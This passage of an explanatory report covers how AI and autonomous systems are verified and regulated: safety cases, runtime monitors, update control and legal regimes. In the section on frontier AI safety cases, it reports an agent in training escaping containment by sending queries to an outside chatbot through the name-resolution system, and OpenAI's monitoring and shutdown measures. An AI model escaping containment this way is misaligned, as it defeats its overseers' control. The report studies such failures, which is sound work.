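Because people disagree about the right norm, some would judge ethical compliance by how an organisation makes decisions and who answers for them. People who can't agree on an outcome may still accept a fair procedure. A procedure can also deal with cases that the rules don't cover, for example by letting a patient who is always double-booked find out why and appeal. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a prototype for emergency departments, which partly follows this approach. It applies rules that clinicians specified,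 its reasoning is open to inspection, and a clinician makes the final judgement.

One objection to checking ethical compliance is that an organisation can follow every step and still treat people badly. The smart home's designers would have approved its rules, and an employer in New York can commission an audit, publish a poor ratio and change nothing. Accountability also tends to come after the harm, whereas AAAI and UKCRC wanted evidence before deployment. They also asked who would be liable when a system causes harm, and listed the owner, the user, the designers, the standards bodies and the verification body, each of which could blame another.

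New York's experience is evidence against a process that requires no particular result and relies on employers to come forward, but it is weaker evidence against process in general. The clinic could publish a limit, such as a maximum difference of three percentage points between the two areas' false-positive rates, and name a manager who must suspend the program if the gap is larger. Patients could dispute the limit, and an auditor could check the figures. With rates of 20% and 5%, the clinic's program would fail. A certificate of ethical compliance, such as the one the European Parliament proposed in 2020, would be most informative if it stated a limit like this and who chose it.

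## Combining the evidence, and keeping it valid when the system changes

The hospital may have a proof about the robot's brakes, a measured detection rate and many test results, but none of these alone shows that the robot is safe enough for the hospital's corridors. Engineers combine such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Standards for railways and cars require one, as Hobbs (2015) notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines recent attempts to write safety cases for the most capable AI models.

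A safety case has a *claim* about the system, *evidence* such as proofs and test results, and an *argument* that explains why the evidence supports the claim. A *defeater* is a reason why any of these might be wrong.

### A safety case for the hospital robot

Suppose the hospital's main claim is that on dry, level corridors, the moving robot touches someone on fewer than one trip in 1,000. The robot can do this only if the network fails to report a person in time or the robot fails to stop after a report. The case therefore needs these supporting claims:

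| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| If the network reports a walking person at 2.97 metres or more, the robot stops before contact | Proof of the braking rule | A wet floor; a running child |
| The network fails to report fewer than one person in 10,000 by that distance | 30,000 recorded encounters without a miss (95% confidence) | Misses that nobody recorded; a new mix of patients |
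| The robot stops when conditions differ from those in the recordings | Tests of a monitor that compares camera images with the recorded ones | Unfamiliar conditions that look familiar |

If there are 20 people per trip and one in ten unreported people fails to step aside, the first two claims limit contact to at most one trip in 5,000. The monitor is there because the detection rate applies only to conditions like those recorded.

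Suppose a cleaner mops the corridor, and the wet floor halves the robot's braking power. If the robot detects a walking person at 2.97 metres, it will still be moving at almost 0.9 metres per second when they meet. In the worst case, the network detects all 20 people at that distance, and they are all walking towards the robot. If each person has a one in ten chance of not stepping aside, the probability of contact on the trip is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The theorem is still true and the detection rate is still correct. The monitor may not raise an alarm either, because a thin film of water hardly changes the image.

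The hospital could repair the case by limiting the robot to 0.9 metres per second, a speed at which it can stop in time even with half its braking power. The hospital would then need evidence that no floor is slippery enough to reduce braking power by more than half.

### Confidence in the parts and in the whole

Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, divides doubts about a safety case into two kinds. "Logic doubt" is doubt about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and formal verification can remove it. "Epistemic doubt" is doubt about whether the premises describe the world accurately, as with the wet floor. Rushby reported that every aircraft incident caused by software up to then had started with flawed requirements, and none with code that failed to implement them. If so, most of the effort in aviation should go into reducing epistemic doubt.

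Even small doubts about premises add up. If a conclusion follows from five premises and an engineer is 98% sure of each, the engineer can be at least 90% sure of the conclusion, by the same rule that combines contracts between components. With 20 such premises, the guaranteed minimum falls to 60%.

These percentages are usually judgements, and combining them doesn't make them more reliable. A NASA review, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found little evidence that any method for calculating confidence in such arguments would give trustworthy results in practice. Most inventors of these methods had shown only that their method gave a plausible answer in one example.

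A cruder measure counts resolved defeaters, so engineers who have thought of ten and resolved nine write 9|10. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. The count is also easy to inflate. A supplier who adds and resolves 90 trivial defeaters can report 99|100 while the one about the wet floor remains unresolved.

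Rushby and Robin Bloomfield proposed a different approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which asks engineers to write arguments whose conclusions follow strictly from their premises, and to record every defeater and how they dealt with it. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), they hold that no single measurement can express confidence in a case, and that an assessor should look separately at the positive argument, the defeaters, and the *residual doubts* that remain after everyone has done their best. Somebody has to accept those doubts by name. This is more useful to a hospital than an overall score of 93%, because a manager can see that the remaining doubt concerns running children and decide whether to keep the robot off the children's ward.

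Rushby also used the idea of confidence to explain an oddity in aviation. The software standard DO-178C sets 69 objectives for software whose failure rate must be below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and 71 where it must be below 10⁻⁹. Two extra objectives can't make software 100 times more reliable. What the extra work does, Rushby argues, is raise confidence that the software has no critical faults at all. If software without faults never fails, then

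probability of failure = probability that it has a fault × probability of failure if it has one

Suppose a nuclear protection system must fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. If assessors can justify a probability of at most 10% that the system has any fault, testing only has to show that it would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000 if it were faulty. That takes about 3,000 demands without a failure instead of 30,000, provided assessors can judge the probability of a fault separately from the failure rate of a faulty system.

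### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the inquiry, described the cause as fuel leaking onto hot pipes. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the aircraft 18 months earlier, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to passages of the inquiry report quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers".

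The report blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Even if no Nimrod had ever had such a fire, by the 3/n rule that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above one fire every ten years across the fleet. The aircraft had also changed over that time, most recently when engineers fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, so much of the record came from earlier configurations.

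Nancy Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) criticised safety cases in general, not just one bad document. The best-known criticism is *confirmation bias*, meaning that people asked to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. In a 2014 mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson added that a prescribed process avoids this bias because engineers who must follow fixed steps don't choose what to show the regulator. Ladkin asked in reply why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf don't suffer badly from it.

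Ladkin's question doesn't refute the charge, and Hobbs reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. But a prescribed process is also biased, because whoever chose its steps had earlier machines in mind. For example, a checklist written for warehouse trolleys would not include patients lying on the floor. Rushby adds that without a written argument, the purpose of some of the required evidence can be unclear.

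Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling would be dangerous under any rules. There is no strong evidence in favor of safety cases either. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection, and concede that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth the cost.

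### Searching for defeaters

Independent review is the usual remedy for confirmation bias, but the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser who did not prevent it. A reviewer who only checks whether the document is complete may share its writers' belief that the system is safe. Review works better when the reviewer's job is to find where the argument fails.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out what should happen when defeaters, or objections to a safety case, succeed. A reviewer of the hospital robot might object that the network has too few examples of patients on the floor. This is an *exploratory* defeater, and if the engineers can't answer it, the detection claim becomes "unsupported". If the reviewer instead produces recordings in which the network missed such patients more often than the limit allows, this is an *exact* defeater, and the claim becomes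 "false". Either way, the main claim loses its support until somebody repairs the argument. The method can't show that reviewers have thought of every defeater, and Rushby thinks this can't be proved.

UL 4600, a standard that the US organisation UL first published in 2020, is meant to help with this. It covers machines that operate without human supervision, and calls for a safety case and an independent assessment. It also lists many hazards and past mistakes, and the case has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The engineers of a delivery robot, for example, would have to consider dirty sensors, misuse and people who behave unpredictably. After release, the manufacturer has to track *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether each important claim in the case still holds.

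UL 4600 does not set a minimum level of safety. An assessor can confirm that the hospital robot's safety case addresses slippery floors, but the manufacturer chooses how many contacts per 1,000 trips are acceptable. A product can therefore conform to the standard with a target that the hospital would reject.

### Safety cases from AI developers

The idea of a safety case has spread to general-purpose AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as a document, usually prepared by the developer, with a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. One company plan compared in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* allows general deployment only after a governance body has approved a safety case.

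OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards for a model during research, use by staff and public release. Moving to the next stage requires a review of both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

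During research, OpenAI relies on containment, which keeps the model off the internet, and on monitoring, which should catch it if containment fails, rather than on the model's own good behaviour. A safety case for training would have to argue that these layers are enough, and the newspaper's account of an incident on 20 September shows how such an argument can partly fail. An agent in training got past containment by sending questions to an outside chatbot through the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since added two independent barriers and a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

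The incident is evidence that several layers help, but it doesn't show how often the monitor misses something, because a miss would raise no alarm to count. The hospital robot's engineers can also list the ways a trolley can touch a person, but nobody has a comparable list for a model that can write and run its own programs.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that checking developers' safety cases is premature because their claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce and publish evidence for other scientists to judge. Cotra works for METR, which carries out such investigations and so has an interest in the recommendation, but the argument is sound, because a reviewer can't search for defeaters to a claim if it's unclear what would count against it. In November 2026, OpenAI's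 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and three other organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

### Three ways a verified system can change

A safety case describes a system at one moment. In 2016 the government agency Innovate UK told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that "no clear paths exist" for verifying and validating autonomous systems whose behaviour changes with time. David Lane of Heriot-Watt University said that traditional software verification methods could not extend to these systems.

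The difficulty depends on what changes. The maker may release an *update*, and then there is a finished new version to test. The system may *learn in use*, so its behaviour changes while it works. Or the *world* may change while the system stays the same, as when winter darkens the corridor.

### Updates and plans approved in advance

After an update, engineers run *regression tests*, which repeat old tests to check whether the new version has broken something. A better average score doesn't rule this out. If the old network missed a person in 20 of 1,000 test pictures and the new one misses a person in ten, the old network could have detected the people in all ten.

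The hospital robot's supplier can replay the 30,000 recorded encounters through a new network overnight. The braking proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it needs no new work. But if the update changes the robot's speed or route, the recordings no longer show what the camera would have captured, and the supplier needs a simulator or new trips.

Reusing a test also weakens it. Suppose the supplier tries 20 networks on the same 3,000 recordings, and each network misses one person in 1,000 on average. Each has about a 5% chance of missing no one in the test, so if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one misses no one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The supplier should set some encounters aside to test only the final version. It can also release that version to a few robots first.

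Under a 2022 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future updates to a medical device in advance. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a program that finds fractures in X-rays, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, but permit release only if the new version finds at least 95% of fractures in every age group. The maker can then release versions that meet the plan without a new application, though any other change may need one.

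This answers Innovate UK for changes that the maker can predict. But the FDA approves the procedure, not each new version, so patients depend on the maker to carry out the tests properly. If a plan let each version be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could reduce the share of fractures found from 99% to 89%. Comparing every version with the original prevents this.

### Learning in use

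Suppose the hospital robot retrained its network every night on the day's pictures. If it makes 30 trips a day and passes 20 people on each, it passes 600 people between retrainings. After a day without a miss, the supplier can say with 95% confidence only that the network misses at most one person in 200, and by the next morning that limit applies to a network that has already been replaced. The supplier can avoid the problem by collecting pictures from all its robots, retraining in the laboratory and releasing the result as an ordinary update.

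If a system has to learn in use, engineers can verify something that doesn't depend on what it learns, such as a *runtime monitor*. A monitor, like the robot's braking rule, checks the system as it runs and triggers a safe response when the system breaks a condition, often by handing control to a simple backup.

Monitors can fail by doing nothing or by intervening when they shouldn't, and Rushby gives an example of each. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost engine power because some of its fuel tanks had run low without warning. Two computers monitored the fuel, and both had faults. The aircraft gave control to the one it ranked as healthier, which could not send out its data, and the backups stayed off because the computers had not reported that both had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. In the second example, from 1997, the flight displays of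 an Airbus A300 restarted while its pilots were trying to recover control.

Rushby therefore treats a monitor's risk as the sum of the harm from dangers it misses and the harm from needless interventions. Making the hospital robot's monitor more cautious reduces the harm from missed dangers but makes the robot stop more often, sometimes in the doorway of the resuscitation room.

Vázquez and colleagues gave their simulated ship a more flexible response. When the updated model predicts a violation, the program marks the most dangerous situation as off limits and checks the model again, repeating this for up to four situations. The ship makes an emergency stop when it meets one of these situations. The method failed in six of the 20 variants. In all six, the predicted probability of a near collision within 50 situations had been above 99% before the program intervened. The method also assumes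 that the ship correctly identifies other vessels and their distances, so a faulty camera could undermine both the original controller and its replacement.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs estimates how far a new picture is from the network's training pictures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses road signs to illustrate three cases the monitor has to catch. A Chinese sign is outside the approved conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training pictures may include too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that the training data covered well.

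A monitor that measures distance from the training data is least able to detect this last gap, because the picture resembles that data. If the hospital's supplier included many pictures of patients on the floor and the network still misses such patients, the measured distance gives no sign of the failure.

False alarms are the other limit. A monitor might flag 95% of unfamiliar encounters and wrongly flag 5% of familiar ones. In a hospital where the robot has 600 encounters a day and one in 1,000 is unfamiliar, it would make about 30 needless stops a day and a justified one roughly every two days. Staff would soon want to switch the monitor off. A stricter threshold for flagging would reduce the stops, but the monitor would miss more unfamiliar encounters.

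Some changes are visible only across many inputs. Hodge and colleagues mention a loosening camera mount that vibrates increasingly, and a network trained on daytime pictures but used at night. The hospital could watch the miss rate itself, as UL 4600's indicators require, but this is slow because failures are rare. If the rate rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the hospital would have a 95% chance of at least one miss within five days. At the old rate the chance would be 26%, so a single miss wouldn't show whether anything had changed.

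### Updating the safety case itself

When a monitor raises an alarm or the supplier releases an update, somebody has to work out which claims still hold. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found this work to be mostly manual, costly and prone to error. The paper proposes an assurance case that software can partly maintain. A label links each claim to its proof, its monitor and the estimated cost of renewing its evidence. If a monitor detects a broken assumption, or confidence in a claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim. After an update, it classifies the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, so that engineers can repeat only the necessary proofs and tests.

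On the hospital robot, a wheel-slip sensor could detect a wet floor and trigger a recheck of the braking claim. The robot could then slow down until the floor dried. A new camera network would require rechecking the detection claim but not the braking proof.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment, and demonstrated it on a scenario in which a robot inspects a nuclear store. Their tool automatically rewrites the matching part of the argument when a probabilistic model checker's results change, but engineers still link the other verification tool's results by hand. The monitoring and updating phases have only been designed, so there is no evidence yet of how often they would reopen the wrong claim or fail to reopen a false one. Such software can track only claims and assumptions that somebody wrote down, so it would not have identified the hot pipes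 that the Nimrod's safety case missed.

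## What lawmakers and regulators require

A careful hospital might want a safety case and 30,000 recorded encounters before it accepts a delivery robot, but the supplier only has to produce what the law requires. In 2016, neither Britain nor the European Union had a general law on AI.

### From the 2016 call to legislation

In October 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations". Its witnesses had disagreed. Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK thought AI would probably eventually need something like the Civil Aviation Authority. Rob Buckingham, a robotics engineer, warned against putting "too much red tape" around driverless cars before anyone knew what the problems were.

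The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, to propose principles and advise on any regulation needed. The Government replied on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The Royal Society (2017) welcomed the Government's "signal" that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and "the soundest regulation". Ministers did not set up the commission, but later that year they announced an advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

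In January 2025 the Government agreed with the committee's successor that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, and promised to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). Such rules would not cover a delivery robot. When a member of the House of Lords asked in March 2026 about plans to regulate AI in robots and machinery, the minister began by citing £52 million for centres that help businesses adopt robots (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

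The EU moved towards a general law. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) called testing in real-life conditions "essential" for identifying a robot's risks, and asked for common criteria for choosing where such experiments could take place. It also held that a robot should need testing, certification and approval in only one member state. This would spare manufacturers repeat tests in other member states, but a robot approved by the most lenient assessor could then be sold across the EU. The resolution therefore called for effective checks on products already on sale. It was a non-binding request to the European Commission, which drafts EU laws.

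In 2020 the European Parliament proposed a European certificate of ethical compliance. Developers of high-risk systems could apply for it, and so could developers of other systems. The proposal left national authorities to work out common criteria together later, so it did not settle which norms a certified system would have to meet. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not include this certificate. Under the Act, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market (the provider) signs a declaration that the system meets the law's requirements.

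### The AI Act's testing duties

Under the EU AI Act, a system can count as high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or marking exams. It can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, for which EU law already requires an outside assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to test a high-risk system before selling it, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. For a camera network, the metric might be the share of people it misses and the threshold might be one in 1,000. The provider has to set the threshold beforehand so that it cannot relax the standard after a disappointing result.

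The Act does not set the threshold, the confidence level or the number of tests. Suppose one supplier promises that its network misses fewer than one person in 1,000, and another promises fewer than one in 50. To show this at 95% confidence, the first needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss and the second about 150. Both have defined a threshold in advance, but a robot that barely met the second threshold would miss 12 people a day if it had 600 encounters daily. An authority could object that one in 50 is not "appropriate", but the article contains no number it could cite.

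Article 9 also requires the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* analyses how the principles of precaution and proportionality shape these controls. The principles help lawyers argue about a threshold, but they don't give engineers the figure they need to plan a test.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, which lets a buyer compare products. The article does not require a margin of error or a sample size, so a provider might comply by printing "96%" without saying how many trials that figure is based on. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 15 also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs become training data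 for later decisions.

These provisions call for tests and statistics, and neither mentions mathematical proof. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows that the Act does not cover research and testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The supplier can therefore test its robot freely in an empty corridor, but a trial among patients may need the safeguards that the law sets for real-world tests.

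### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 sets out the *conformity assessment*, the legal procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements for sale. For seven of the eight groups of uses in Annex III, including hiring and education, the text published by activeMind.legal prescribes "internal control", in which the provider assesses itself and no outsider has to see the system before it goes on sale. SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to check its own quality management, examine its own technical documents, and confirm that the system's design and its monitoring after sale match those documents.

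The remaining group is biometrics, which includes facial recognition. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider that has fully applied the relevant official standards or specifications may choose internal control or a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Otherwise, the provider must use a notified body. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

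For safety components of products, the assessment normally follows the procedure in the law that covers the product. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of procedure also changes what the law requires of the assessing organisations, and identifies "regulatory blind spots".

A substantial change to a system requires a new assessment. If the system keeps learning, the provider can avoid this by describing the expected changes in the original assessment, as with the FDA's change plans for medical devices.

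### The delay and the missing standards

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

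The main reason was a lack of technical standards. A *harmonised standard* is a document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, so these standards could turn a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" into a test procedure. In 2023 the Commission asked for them by April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. The amendment of July 2026 still refers to the standards' "delayed availability" and says that many countries were also late in setting up the authorities and assessment procedures.

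AAAI and UKCRC had called research on verification a prerequisite for informed regulation, and the delay supports them, because lawmakers agreed that providers must test against thresholds before engineers had agreed how. The new timetable is tight. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidance on combining the Act's duties with those of product laws, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring after sale, three months before the first duties apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission must also request unified standards, so that a company can follow one set to satisfy both the AI Act and its product law.

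Older systems get even more time. A company that sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 may keep selling the same type and model after 2 December without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies therefore don't have to withdraw working products, but they have a reason to leave a known weakness unfixed, since a thorough redesign would make all the duties apply at once.

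There may also be too few assessors. According to the amendment's preamble, notified bodies authorised under existing product laws may, under certain conditions, assess AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. They will need authorisation under the AI Act itself by the end of that period in January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin.

### A delivery robot as machinery

The amendment treats machines, including the hospital robot, separately. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, has its own safety requirements and assessment procedures. Manufacturers feared having to satisfy two laws for one robot, so the EU exempted machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements. In principle, manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

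The Commission must add the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, and these additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Suppliers may therefore sell robots under the new Machinery Regulation for up to a year and a half without meeting the added AI requirements. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

The Machinery Regulation already requires an outside assessment for learning systems that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* considers the treatment of these systems central to the rules. "Self-evolving behaviour" plainly covers a robot that retrains its person detector every night. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a detector that learned in the laboratory and no longer changes, although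 a "person" is equally difficult to specify for both.

The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A part now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The robot's person detector has a safety function, but the language model at the dispatch desk does not, because its purpose is to make deliveries efficient. The model could still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger somebody, for example by sending urgent blood to the wrong ward.

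The Parliament's 2017 request for real-life tests has also become law. The amendment lets member states allow real-world trials of machinery and other products that the AI Act covers only indirectly, under a national framework of safeguards.

### Rules for automated driving

UN vehicle regulations apply in the EU, Britain, Japan and many other countries, where a manufacturer needs official approval before it sells a type of car. The United States does not take part, and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention. Its first version, for speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, contains a rule for a slower car that cuts in ahead. If v is the speed at which the gap is closing, in metres per second, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more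 than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Multiplying by v turns this into a distance, v²/12 + 0.35v, which has the same form as the hospital robot's stopping distance, with a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 11.8 metres. The rule assumes that the other car holds its speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. An inspector can test compliance on a track and get a clear pass or fail.

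No list of such formulas could cover a whole city, so the regulation also requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general, with a final vote planned for June. The draft relies mainly on the safety case, supported by an audit of how the company manages safety, track and road tests, and monitoring in service.

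A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles comes closer to setting a number for overall safety, suggesting an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 30 million hours without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 34 years to reach that total, so before release a manufacturer has to use simulation and argument to support a claim that its vehicles meet the limit.

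Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Government then authorises each type of vehicle, and a named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. In June 2025 the Government said it expected to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

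A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than an average one, but nobody records crashes by how careful the driver usually is. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is relative to all human drivers, including drunk ones. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's 183 crashes would compare with 512 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 64%. The true ratio is unknown, so a company can show that it meets this standard much more easily in a single scenario, such as a cut-in, than for driving as a whole.

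### Aircraft and weapons

Aviation regulators require a disciplined development process because no feasible test can show that software meets the target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Engineers must trace every line of code to a requirement, but they cannot trace a neural network's weights this way because the weights are learned in training rather than written by hand.

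In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on "learning assurance". The developer defines the operating conditions, shows that the training data represent them, and estimates how well the network will perform on data it has not seen. The developer then checks that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the trained one. Developers may use formal methods, among others, to check a network's stability, but they do not have to. The guidance covers systems that assist or work with people and that have finished learning before approval. In November 2025 EASA proposed more detailed specifications based on this guidance.

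The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety likewise separates systems that have finished learning from those that learn in service. It recommends starting with uses where a failure would do little harm and building on experience. This applies the staged release that suits driverless cars to whole categories of equipment. The EU's AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but aviation authorities keep their own approval procedures.

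Military systems fall outside the AI Act. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to undergo "rigorous" verification and validation and realistic testing against opponents who adapt. Senior officials must also approve certain weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work. The directive sets no error rate for recognising targets, so the officials decide what rate is acceptable. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

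The directive requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Britain has been less specific. At a UN meeting in 2015, it doubted the value of new rules and relied on existing humanitarian law, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. Britain has also said that its weapons will always be under human control. The campaign group Article 36 replied that officials needed to explain what form this control would take. That request is fair, because nobody can test whether a weapon meets this commitment until officials specify what the human does.

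### Rules for the most capable AI models

The 2026 delay does not affect the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which are separate from those for high-risk systems. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but it sets no numerical threshold for passing the evaluations.

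A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail. Developers who sign its safety chapter describe in advance which risks they would not accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Companies that follow the code are not presumed to comply with the law, as they would be if they followed a harmonised standard, the European Union notes in the amendment. Developers carry out or commission the evaluations, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to meet the requirements. The Commission will also carry out the pre-sale assessment of some AI systems that the AI Office supervises, where the law requires an outside assessor.

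No US federal statute requires developers to test such models before release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. The Act does not require developers to use outside evaluators, and no official approves the release. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced model.

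China has the most explicit pass marks. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. Under technical requirements published in 2024, they must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and people checking the model's answers to 1,000 of them must find at least 90% acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

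These tests deal mainly with content, including political content that the state prohibits, so a high score is weak evidence that a model couldn't help somebody build a weapon. Because the questions are sampled at random, a model with a true rate of 89% would reach the 90% mark about one time in six, and a company that tried several times would probably pass. Results from a single sample should therefore exceed 90% by a margin.

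None of these regimes requires a mathematical proof:

| Regime | Evidence required | Who judges | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Tests and statistics, with thresholds the provider chooses | Usually the provider | Before sale, then monitoring; from December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment and tests; AI requirements to follow | The maker, or an outside body for self-evolving safety functions | Before sale; from January 2027 |
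| UN Regulation 157 | Tests with numerical limits, plus an audited argument | National approval authority | Before sale, then reporting |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Evidence of safety matching careful and competent drivers | Government | Before use, then investigation of incidents |
| European and US aviation guidance | Argument from the development process, tests and statistics; proof optional | Aviation authority | Before use, then reporting |
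| US Directive 3000.09 | Verification, validation and realistic tests | Defence officials | Before fielding, and after changes |
| EU rules for the most capable models | Evaluations and a written risk assessment | The developer, supervised by the AI Office | Before release and afterwards |
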